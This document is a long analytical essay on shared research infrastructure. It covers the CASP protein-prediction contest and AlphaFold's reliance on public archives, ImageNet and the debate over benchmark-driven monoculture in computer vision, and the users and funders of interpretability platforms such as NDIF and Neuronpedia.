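Researchers who predicted protein structures needed a fair way to tell which methods worked. John Moult, a computational biologist, and colleagues started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to provide one, and it has run every two years since. The organisers ask experimental laboratories which protein structures they are about to determine, then post the amino-acid sequences of those proteins. Competitors submit predicted structures, and assessors compare these with the measured ones.

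The laboratories agree to publish nothing about the structure until the competitors have finished. In return, they can co-author papers in CASP's special journal issue. Assessors can't compete in the category they judge. According to CASP (2026), more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for the 2024 round.

The best-known score is the Global Distance Test (GDT). An assessor overlays the predicted chain on the measured one and counts how many amino acids lie close to their true positions, using four distances:

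GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. If a prediction places 30% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, it scores 60. A prediction earns points at the looser distances for getting the overall shape roughly right, so competitors can see progress long before anyone has a precise answer.

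A competitor can't tune a program to answers that nobody has published. Each round brings new proteins, so a method that happened to suit the last set has little advantage in the next. ImageNet, by contrast, kept the same test set for years. Competitors can still tune their programs to the scoring formula, or to the sort of protein that laboratories usually supply. CASP's assessors may therefore add new measures, but where possible they also apply the old ones so that people can compare rounds.

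New structures to test predictions against are expensive to obtain. The organisers obtained about 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds, and each required an experiment that somebody else had paid for. The test also works only because experiments can check the predictions. Chen explains in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that a prediction either matches the measured structure or it doesn't.

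### Twenty-five years of slow progress, then AlphaFold

Chen reports that scores generally ranged from the 30s to the 50s until 2020. Moult thinks the contest was useful even then, because it exposed fashionable methods as "duds" that people would otherwise have pursued for years.

AlphaFold first entered CASP in 2018. DeepMind reported that AlphaFold accurately predicted 24 of 43 protein segments for which competitors had no similar structure to copy, compared with 14 for the next best method. In 2020, a redesigned version, AlphaFold2, reached a median score of 92.4 across all targets, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimentally determined structures. In 2022, CASP also recorded a large improvement in predictions of complexes, in which several proteins fit together. Most of that improvement came from AlphaFold2 and methods built around it.

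The field has clearly concentrated on one family of methods, but not in the way Hooker and Arthur worried about. AlphaFold2 won a blind test that any group could enter, against rivals that had been competing for decades. Older approaches survive where deep learning has not beaten them. In 2024, for example, deep learning was usually no better than older approaches at predicting the shapes of RNA and DNA.

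After results in 2024 suggested a plateau, CASP's organisers asked for 2026 problems that current programs get wrong, such as antibodies bound to their targets. The rule of thumb in CASP's call for targets is that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3 can model it well. A fixed benchmark would have kept rewarding small improvements on a largely solved problem.

University groups now lead some categories. A team led by Boston University placed first for protein complexes in 2024 (Stanton 2025, *Predicting the Future of Protein Science*). In CASP's 2026 results, a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including one for immune complexes. Its program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best result (Mao and Yang 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Xinhua news agency). The team also had access to a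 national supercomputer.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without showing how the chain gets there, so high scores do not mean that biologists understand folding. The orbit-predicting model that Channing and Ghosh describe has the same limit. CASP's organizers never claimed that the competition tested for that kind of understanding.

The contest costs little. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the record of a grant that began in 2012, shows an award of $638,990 for 2023. That is less than a tenth of the US archive centre's budget. The grant period ended in May 2025, but the 2026 round went ahead, and CASP's website still lists the National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor. Bigler-Coyne (2021), writing for the same institute, lists other contests that CASP inspired, including one on how proteins interact and another on what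 they do.

### What AlphaFold took from public archives

AlphaFold2 depended on public data at almost every step.

1. The training examples were structures from the Protein Data Bank. Each gave the network a sequence and the correct shape to compare with its own prediction.
2. To predict a new protein, the program searches public sequence databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines them up.
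3. The network looks for patterns in this alignment. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one had to fit a change in the other. University researchers had developed this idea. Debora Marks, whose group at Harvard pioneered some of the earlier prediction methods, is one of them.
4. The network turns these clues into coordinates for every atom. CASP then provided an independent check that the result was right.

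The databases help general-purpose AI predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tests coding agents on this task within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they could not.

DeepMind supplied the computing and the staff. It reported training AlphaFold2 on 128 cores of Google's own chips for about eleven days. That is more than most academic laboratories had, but a well-funded university could have paid for one such run. The many failed experiments before it and the large team of engineers working full-time on one problem were probably harder to match. Once DeepMind showed that the approach worked, others caught up quickly. In 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, whose accuracy came close to AlphaFold2's.

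### Who gained

DeepMind's free AlphaFold collection gives biologists more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every protein in the main public sequence database. The benefit is largest for organisms that few structural biologists study. Experiments have covered only about 4% of the proteins of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the plant that botanists use as a standard species, and the predictions cover the rest. Researchers have used AlphaFold in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops.

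Google gained as well. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and DeepMind launched a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the research. The Protein Data Bank attaches no conditions to its data, so DeepMind had no obligation to the laboratories whose structures it had used. It gave the AlphaFold2 predictions away anyway. It released AlphaFold3's weights only for academic research, a restriction similar to Celera's terms for academic users, but independent groups have since built their own versions of the model.

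Free access to a company's product depends on the company. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that the decision to make AlphaFold free had caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. The database and the prediction server remain online. Moult doubts that the team's break-up will do much harm, since others now carry on the work.

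Many drug companies also benefit from the archive by keeping a copy behind their firewalls and combining it with structures they have never published. They probably hold 100,000 or more structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, equal to nearly half of the public archive. In CASP's 2024 round, public programs' predictions of such structures often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where there was little similar data to learn from.

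Companies could release many of their older structures without losing any commercial advantage, but few have a reason to go first. An open project, OpenBind, has started to produce such data. In August 2026 it released 717 new structures and an open model (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Those structures amount to less than 1% of what the companies are thought to hold.

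### Proteins that crystallise easily

The archive accepts any protein structure that meets its standards, but laboratories can deposit only what they can measure. For most of the archive's history, this meant proteins that form good crystals. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and electron microscopy do not need crystals. NMR works on proteins in solution but suits mainly small ones, while electron microscopy suits large ones and became much sharper during the 2010s. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* gives each method's share for the early 2010s.

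| Method | Share of archive, early 2010s | Share, January 2025 | New structures in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray crystallography | 87% | 83% | 9,241 |
| NMR | 12% | 6% | 311 |
| Electron microscopy | under 1% | 11% | 5,793 |

Membrane proteins, which sit in the oily layer around a cell, were the most underrepresented. They tend to lose their shape when removed from that layer, so they are hard to crystallise. Roughly a quarter of the genes in most organisms encode them, but they make up only a few per cent of the archive. Disordered proteins have no fixed shape, so a crystal can capture them only in part or in an unusual state.

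These gaps affect the predictions. In 2021 DeepMind reported confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, whereas experiments had covered 17%. Many of the amino acids without confident predictions lie in disordered stretches, where there may be no single shape to predict. CASP still lists membrane proteins among the critical weaknesses of current programs, along with viral and parasite proteins, which have few known relatives in the sequence databases. A gap in either kind of archive can therefore weaken predictions. Programs also do poorly on proteins that switch between several shapes, perhaps partly because a crystal usually records only one.

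Someone without training in the methods may not notice any of this. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* warns that many users treat a model from the archive as the one true structure, when it is an interpretation of measurements that may be incomplete.

Funders have tried to fill the gaps directly. From 2000 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences ran the Protein Structure Initiative, which aimed to determine an example of every distinct protein shape. In its first seven years it produced about 40% of the novel structures that entered the archive. Its cost was expected to exceed $750 million by 2010, about a hundred times the US centre's current annual spending. Critics argued that the money would have done more good in small laboratories pursuing particular biological questions. The programme still shows that a funder can change what an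 archive contains by paying for records that individual laboratories have little reason to produce.

On balance, the archive stayed open to new questions, and the evidence for this is clearer than the evidence that the genome data spread attention to new genes. Its persistent gaps came mainly from the difficulty of the experiments, and they began to close when electron microscopy improved.

### Proteins last longer than AI models

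Sperm whale myoglobin, the first protein to have its structure determined, has the same shape today as when John Kendrew measured it in the 1950s. Burley and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 10,000 basic shapes account for the vast majority of natural proteins, so a structure solved by one laboratory often helps with proteins it never studied. The archive could therefore become more useful over half a century, and AlphaFold2 needed nearly all the data collected in that time.

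Interpretability researchers study objects that go out of date much sooner than proteins do. Google DeepMind's feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 date from 2024, and Neuronpedia's software already supports Gemma 4. The old dictionaries still describe Gemma 2 as well as before, because its weights have not changed, but people who worry about the safety of current models have less reason to consult them. Unless features carry over from one model to the next as shapes do between proteins, someone has to pay for new dictionaries for each model.

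Software, file formats and sharing habits can outlast any single model, but they have to be adopted in time to be useful. Crystallographers took 23 years to replace a file format and 37 years to require everyone to deposit their measurements.

DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025), in *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, argue that biologists need not wait another fifty years for the next archive of this kind. They propose grants of $1–5 million to choose a dataset and set its standards, then $10–50 million to collect it. They expect the choice alone to take up to a year. In that time, an AI developer may replace the model that an interpretability dataset was meant to describe.

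## Computer vision: did a common benchmark narrow the methods?

CASP's organisers can rely on laboratories to measure proteins, but no instrument can measure what a photograph shows. Researchers in computer vision, who write programs that interpret images, therefore had to pay people to label photographs. The resulting collection, ImageNet, became the field's main benchmark. Within two years of one famous result on it, almost every competitor had changed methods.

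### Building ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to collect 500 to 1,000 images each for most of the 80,000 categories in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets by kind. A German shepherd, for example, is also a working dog, a dog and a mammal. They found candidate images by entering each category's names into image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures, so they also searched for longer phrases, such as "whippet dog", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

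Many of the results showed something else, so a person had to check every one. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?* that they first planned to use undergraduates. Checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories, three times per image and at two images a second, would have taken 19 years without a break. They also considered having software do part of the sorting, but then the collection could only have been as good as the programs of the time.

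The ImageNet team eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries compared candidate images with a definition of the category and marked the matches. Several people voted on each image, with more votes for difficult categories such as Burmese cats. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, note that the website let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some later regretted, and that no university could have afforded the work otherwise. By 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

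### The contest

From 2010 to 2017 the team ran a yearly contest on a small part of this collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. From 2012, competitors received about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories to train their programs, another 50,000 to check their progress (the validation set), and 100,000 test photographs without labels. They sent their answers for the test photographs to a server for scoring. The organisers withheld the correct answers, as CASP's do, but reused the test photographs.

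Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry would have been wrong if the label was "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses:

top-5 error = test images whose label is not among the five guesses / all test images

The organisers also tried counting only each program's first guess, and penalising a program more for mistaking a dog for a ship than for another breed of dog. The competitors ranked in the same order on all three measures, so the organisers kept the simplest.

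The organisers' choice of categories also affected what the benchmark measured. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120 out of 1,000 categories. A good score then depended partly on distinguishing similar breeds, such as the Cardigan Welsh corgi and the Pembroke.

### How AlexNet changed the field's mind

| Year | Teams | Lowest top-5 error | Winning method |
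|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 6 | 15.3% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.2% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |

The early winners worked in stages. Experts wrote procedures that described small patches of an image, for example by the directions of the edges in them. Other procedures combined these descriptions into a summary of the whole image, and a fairly simple classifier learned to sort the summaries. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters that learned directly from the pixels. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team's entry.

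Koch and Peterson point out that the design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a 1989 network with about 10,000 parameters. The main advance was a program that trained a much larger version on graphics cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each at release. The winning score slightly overstates the method's performance because it came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. But five networks trained only on the contest's images reached an error rate of 16.4%, and a single one reached 18.2%, eight points lower than the runner-up.

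Most researchers had given up on neural networks by then. The networks were slow to train, needed a lot of manual tuning, and were not guaranteed to find the best solution. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around them and doubts that researchers would have changed their minds so soon without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood.

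The shared score was persuasive because sceptics could not complain that the Toronto team had picked an easy dataset or a flattering measure. The organisers had chosen both, the sceptics' own side had competed under the same rules, and the team had never seen the test labels. The team's lead was about ten points, with a margin of error of about half a point. Krizhevsky and colleagues also published their code, so sceptics could try the method instead of arguing about it. The new method's advantage was too large to miss, even though a method with many users can hold off a better rival in Arthur's adoption model.

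By 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks, and by 2014 almost all did. The change took slightly longer in a second task, finding every object in a scene. The 2013 winner of that task still relied on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to adjust the results.

The score also freed researchers from the habit of favoring methods they could explain. Koch and Peterson recount that at a 2017 conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that preferring methods with a good theory to methods that worked better was like looking for lost keys under a street light. In his analogy, theory was the street light and results on real tasks drew people away from it, whereas critics of shared tools usually compare the benchmark to the street light.

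### Concentration on a few datasets

After neural networks became the dominant method, researchers also settled on a small number of datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) using Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. They grouped the papers from 2015 to 2020 into 133 research communities, one for each task, such as recognising faces or judging whether a review is positive.

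For each community they calculated the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality from 0 to 1 that Phan and colleagues used for research on proteins. If xᵢ is the number of times the community used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄)

Suppose a community has four datasets and uses them 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The most-used dataset differs from each of the other three by 60, and the formula counts every pair in both directions, so the sum of the differences is 6 × 60 = 360. The average is 25, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and G is 0.45. The formula gives low values when there are few datasets, so Koch and colleagues multiply by n / (n − 1), here 4/3, which gives 0.60.

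By 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as in this example. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, that rise would have taken the leading dataset from about 62 uses in every hundred to 70.

Researchers had other datasets available. Most communities created more datasets than they imported, but did much of their work on the imported ones.

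| Median community | All fields | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets made for the community's own task | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |
| Use of datasets borrowed from other tasks | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |

Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.5% of papers on it tested programs on datasets made for that purpose. Many used ImageNet, a dataset designed for recognising objects. A borrowed dataset can work well, but high scores on it may reflect the wrong qualities.

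The supply of datasets was even more concentrated. Koch and colleagues traced 43,140 dataset uses in 26,535 papers to the institutions that introduced the datasets. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses. Including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image collections left out for a technical reason, would reduce that number to seven. This concentration is not surprising, because large datasets are expensive to make, but it gives a few universities and companies a lot of influence over what everyone else works on. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

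Research on language was an exception. Its communities created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer. Concentration also rose more slowly, and it may not have risen at all, as the direction of the trend depends on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than images, or that larger communities can better sustain their own datasets, but they leave the question open. If the first explanation is right, benchmarks that are easier to build should lead to less concentration.

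ImageNet's history fits this pattern. Fei-Fei and Deng write that they did not expect so few researchers to use its hierarchy of categories. The full archive was open to many questions, but most people who trained networks on ImageNet used only the million or so images from the scored contest and ignored the other 13 million.

Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare methods without testing them on the same data. Their study also counts datasets rather than methods, and many different methods could compete on a single dataset.

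### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson argue that the methods narrowed as well. They call the result a *monoculture*, after the practice of farming a single crop, which gives high yields but little variety. They trace it to the 1980s, when AI had not delivered what researchers promised and funders had lost patience. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then made groups compete on measurable tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA's money and authority with making such competition the norm.

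For about 25 years the field remained varied, with decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks each popular for a time. They were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds, such as how easy they were to explain, how little data they needed or what one could prove about them. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced these curves with tables of accuracy alone.

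Koch and Peterson then estimated how many papers appeared on each family of methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other methods stayed flat. They describe the other methods as having faded away, which slightly overstates the decline, since the number of papers held steady and only their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

They blame career incentives first. If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method. Companies had similar reasons. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing was certain to bring some improvement, whereas nobody could predict a breakthrough. This resembles the choice in the streetlight model of Hoelzemann and colleagues, where a fairly good known option stops people from exploring. New institutions also formed around deep learning.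 *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for it in 2013, which became one of the field's leading venues.

According to Koch and Peterson, the field sacrificed what the benchmark score did not measure. Large networks use far more data and electricity than the methods they replaced, and people find it much harder to understand how these networks reach their answers, which is the problem interpretability researchers now face.

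The field had benchmarks for 25 years without becoming a monoculture, which suggests that benchmarks alone do not cause one. The field narrowed when one family of methods began to improve reliably with more computing, just as graphics cards and large datasets made the computing worthwhile and technology companies were ready to pay for it. All of this happened within a few years, so nobody can say how much the benchmark contributed.

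It is also unclear whether the older methods got a fair test. They were scored the same way on the same images and could use the same chips. A team from Amsterdam trained its classifier on a graphics card when it won one of the 2011 tasks. But Koch and Peterson say that no other family of methods could benefit as much from such cards or from so much data. The older methods therefore lost fairly on 2012 hardware, but Hooker's question of how they would have done on chips designed for them remains open. Donoho's belief that other designs could have matched AlexNet, given the same effort, is equally hard to test now that so few people work on them.

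How narrow the field looks also depends on how one counts methods. "Deep learning" covers many designs, and researchers kept inventing new ones after 2012. But Koch and Peterson argue that this exploration largely stopped between 2017 and 2021, when their history ends. Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They consider it unanswerable whether the field would have done better without a monoculture, but they even present its success under one as a challenge to the common belief that science needs undirected exploration.

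### Did the scores measure anything real?

If years of competition had only taught programs the quirks of one set of photographs, the field would have converged on methods that only appeared to be better. Statisticians have long advised researchers to lock test data away, because everyone who adjusts a method after seeing its score fits it a little more closely to that test. But researchers often compared their programs on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public.

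*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested programs on 10,000 new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible, with the same instructions to workers and images from the same period. The programs did worse on the new photographs than on the original ones. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) interprets this as a sign that the programs had fitted themselves too closely to the old data and could not cope with slightly harder images.

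The order of the programs hardly changed, however. On one of the easier versions of the new test, the eleven best programs lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points of top-5 accuracy, and none moved more than one place. Even those moves mean little, because the programs that swapped places were within a few tenths of a point of each other. If the leaders had owed their position to quirks of the old test, some should have dropped well down the list.

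The best defence of benchmarks rests on this result. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", since by the usual rules of statistics they should have failed. It accepts most of the complaints against them, including that they favour large companies, but argues that a benchmark's main job is to rank methods reliably. A researcher choosing a program to build on needs to know which is better, and can accept a score that is a few points too high.

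The defence works well within its scope, but the eleven programs were all deep neural networks, and four of the designs appeared twice, in different software. Because the programs were so similar, their stable order is weak evidence of how a neglected kind of method would rank. It also cannot show that accuracy on these 1,000 categories was the right goal.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test images themselves and found only five mistakes, or 0.3%. In 2020, as Luccioni and Crawford report, Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images with a more careful procedure, and about 3,500 of them, or 7%, ended up with no label. The organisers had divided the same pool of photographs at random into validation and test sets, so the difference probably comes from the standard the checkers applied. Confirming a suggested label is easier than deciding afresh what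 a picture shows. Tsipras and colleagues found that many photographs have several reasonable labels but only one official one, because the original workers were told to ignore any other objects in the picture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) also reports overlapping categories and duplicate images.

These flaws matter more as programs improve. A few per cent of bad labels could not have produced AlexNet's lead of ten points. But by 2016 the best top-5 error was about 3%, and at that level a program can gain as much by learning the labellers' habits as by recognising objects better. Beyer and colleagues concluded that many of the later gains came from peculiarities of the dataset. A person who took the test got 5.1% wrong, partly because they didn't know the breeds or didn't realise that a category existed, so "better than a human"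 partly meant knowing the breeds and categories better. *Position* (2026), an essay on how the field judges research, cites evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set, and that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the reported improvements.

Skill at the contest carried over to some other tasks. Two teams in the object-finding task scored 1.3 and 3.4 points higher when they added the contest's labelled photographs to their programs' training data. In 2014 the same Google team won both that task and the main one. But both tasks used similar photographs from the web, so these results are weak evidence of how well the skill carries over to medical scans or satellite images. *Position* warns that the usual ways of testing such transfer can mislead.

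Correcting ImageNet was easier than getting researchers to use the corrected version. After critics objected to offensive labels for people, ImageNet's makers cut the full collection's categories for people from 2,832 to 158 and released the result in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 published models, including 20 from after that release. Only one was trained on the new version, and 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offered.

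### Who could afford to compete

ImageNet clearly brought people in at first. The data had taken years and tens of thousands of workers to prepare, and competitors got it free. After AlexNet showed that two gaming graphics cards were enough to compete, the number of teams rose from 6 to 24 in a year. Andrew Howard, a consultant competing alone, entered in 2013 and got an error of 13.6%, lower than AlexNet's a year earlier. The 2014 teams included universities in Iran, the Czech Republic and South Korea. Entries reached 172 in 2016.

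The winning method then made competing more expensive, because larger networks kept scoring better. The review *Intelligent Computing* (2022) reports that the largest AI model of 2020 needed six million times as much computing as AlexNet, the 2012 network. *Green AI* (2019) describes a Google project that trained more than 12,800 networks to find one good design, far beyond what most researchers could afford. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent about $6 billion.

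People without such budgets could still do research, though mostly without achieving the top benchmark results. A Stanford course made a small version of ImageNet in 2015, with 100,000 tiny pictures in 200 categories, and researchers still use it to test methods that need little computing power. Others download a finished network and adapt it. Koch and Peterson think open models give universities relief but not independence, because a company has already made the expensive decisions about design and data.

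ImageNet therefore overturned one consensus and then helped establish another. A common score makes it easy to see when an unpopular method is already better, but it does little for a method that might become better after ten years of work. Neural networks were in that position for much of the 1990s and 2000s, when a small group of researchers kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods. ImageNet let that group prove their case in 2012, but it could not have supported their work in the years before.

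## Who uses the interpretability platforms, who pays and who chooses what they carry

ImageNet's organisers could count the entrants to its annual contest. Interpretability platforms have no comparable contest, so most evidence about who uses them comes from the platforms' own figures, which measure popularity better than participation.

### What the platforms report about their users

By NDIF's count in June 2026, researchers had published more than 110 papers using the service or its library, NNsight. Its Discord chat group had over 1,200 members, and more than 850 people had starred NNsight on GitHub, which is how programmers bookmark code they like.

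These numbers are only a rough guide to use. NNsight also runs on a researcher's own machine, so some of the 110 papers may not have used NDIF's servers. NDIF asks users to email the team about their publications, so it may miss papers by people who forget. Joining a chat group takes one click, so some members may not use the tools. Neuronpedia's home page gives the size of its collection but not the number of visitors.

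These figures don't separate newcomers from people who could already study large models, so they don't show whether the platforms broadened participation. Someone could make that comparison for NDIF's 110 papers, as Murray and colleagues did for engineered mice, by looking up whether each team had worked on models of that size before and whether its university had a cluster that could run them. Until then, it remains possible that well-equipped groups wrote most of the papers and would have written them without NDIF.

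Research on the platforms shows some signs of moving into new topics. Northeastern University, which runs NDIF, presented a poster about the service to neuroscientists. *NDIF* lists work on how models represent several languages, how they process sentences, and whether they can reason about other people's beliefs. Psychologists and linguists have long asked these questions, but computer scientists may have borrowed them without any psychologists joining in. The poster also suggests that neuroscientists treat a language model as a stand-in for a brain, because they can record and alter every signal in it.

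Anyone in the world can use NNsight, but only people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use the models that NDIF hosts. Cheaper Landsat images especially helped researchers in lower-income countries, but a researcher in Nairobi who wants to use NDIF's models first has to find a US collaborator, which is easiest for people who are already well connected. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany hosts a smaller European counterpart, eDIF, which also uses NNsight. Sixteen researchers took part in its 2025 pilot.

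The plans for teaching are more ambitious than the published results. NDIF works with PIT-UN, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, not all of which necessarily teach with NDIF. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes workshops for students from across the country, who would then act as local experts at their own institutions. Many laboratories in the Worm Community System depended on one such person, often a student who would eventually graduate. Workbench, NDIF's code-free web application, may help more in classes.

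### Public money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million to build NDIF. The US centre of the Protein Data Bank spends that much in about fourteen months. The full subsidy for NDIF is larger than the grant, because NDIF runs on Delta, a University of Illinois computing system that NSF also pays for.

NDIF's share of Delta, eight H200 graphics processors and 24 older A40s, is small by the standards of AI companies. The H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B but not for both it and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 at once. In June, NDIF listed both models as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot". This presumably means that people who want the largest models sometimes have to wait for them to load, although avoiding that wait was one of the main advantages of a shared service.

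When NSF announced the grant in 2024, its programme director for NDIF linked the project to President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NDIF survived. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) presents it as part of a national effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. NDIF still allows the same experiments, although the reasons for funding it have changed with the government. NSF's clearest influence is on who may use the machines.

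That national effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which lends researchers computing, data and models from federal agencies and private companies. NSF started it as a pilot in 2024, and after two years it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in every state. NSF later reported a total of over 800 projects and said it is setting up a permanent operations centre to run the NAIRR website, train users and take over the pilot's functions. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose head of innovation also sits on NDIF's advisory board. The San Diego centre's press release, SDSC (2026), is numbered 20260901, which dates the decision to the start of September.

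NAIRR serves all of science. NDIF is one of five projects NSF picked out for the anniversary, and the others concern crop pests, cancer treatment, the security of coding assistants, and knots. NAIRR's reach across the states is impressive, but OpenMined, which works with NAIRR's users, reports in *Two Years In* that poorly resourced institutions are still only a fraction of those users. OpenMined argues that this is because researchers need training and continuing help as well as a website listing the resources. NSF now plans regional centres that would offer teaching along with computing.

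### Does the money set the agenda?

The government funds NDIF. NDIF lists eleven people on its external advisory board, all from universities or their computing centres and none from an AI company. One of them works at the centre that hosts NDIF's computers. The board only advises, and the director and the four other lead researchers are all at Northeastern.

Neuronpedia depends on private donors. Its home page lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic, but not how much each gave. Most of the donors other than Anthropic are charitable funders with an interest in AI safety. Anthropic also makes many of the tools that the site displays, so what the site promotes matters. The site labels nine releases "featured".

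| Maker | Featured releases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jacobian Lens; natural language autoencoders; HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads |
| Anthropic's fellowship programme | Circuit Tracer; Assistant Axis, a tool for monitoring and stabilising a model's character |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope; Gemma Scope 2 |
| OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | Circuit tracing that includes attention |
| Adam Karvonen and Can Rager | SAE Bench |

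Anthropic's staff and fellows made five of the nine, and Google DeepMind made two more. Of the 26 releases without the label, the site credits only four to companies (two to OpenAI, one to Alibaba and one to Goodfire). Most of the others come from individuals, universities and small research groups, and one researcher, David Chanin, contributed five. Individuals can get their work onto the site, but visitors see the companies' work first.

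This does not show that Anthropic is prominent because it donated. Its interpretability team is one of the largest, and the site would probably feature a tool like Circuit Tracer whoever funded the site. Google DeepMind has two featured releases, though it is not among the named donors. Neuronpedia also carries work from Anthropic's competitors and hosts AxBench, the Stanford project that found that simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. A donor trying to control the agenda would have had reason to object to some of this work.

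The companies probably have more influence through what they supply. Only a company could afford to train Gemma Scope, so Google DeepMind decided which models would have a complete set of dictionaries. Makers of open-weight models have similar power, because nobody can put a model on Neuronpedia until its developer releases it. Google and Alibaba made 30 of the 40 models listed there. They can affect what people study without telling them what to do, because a student who wants to start work this week will start with what is already available.

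Developers also decide how much of a model's training history to release. In November 2026 the non-profit institute Ai2 published Olmicro, five small language models with copies saved throughout training, along with the code and training logs. Researchers can follow an ability as it develops, or take a copy from halfway through and train it differently from there. They can do neither with most open-weight models. But the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the models that worry safety researchers.

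### What remains closed

Interpretability researchers usually study models that are much less capable than the best ones. NDIF's team surveyed 184 recent studies and found a 40% difference between the two groups of models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the cost of running large open models, which NDIF was built to reduce. The rest comes from companies' decision to keep their best models closed. More public computing can't change that, because outsiders can study a closed model's internals only if its developer gives them access.

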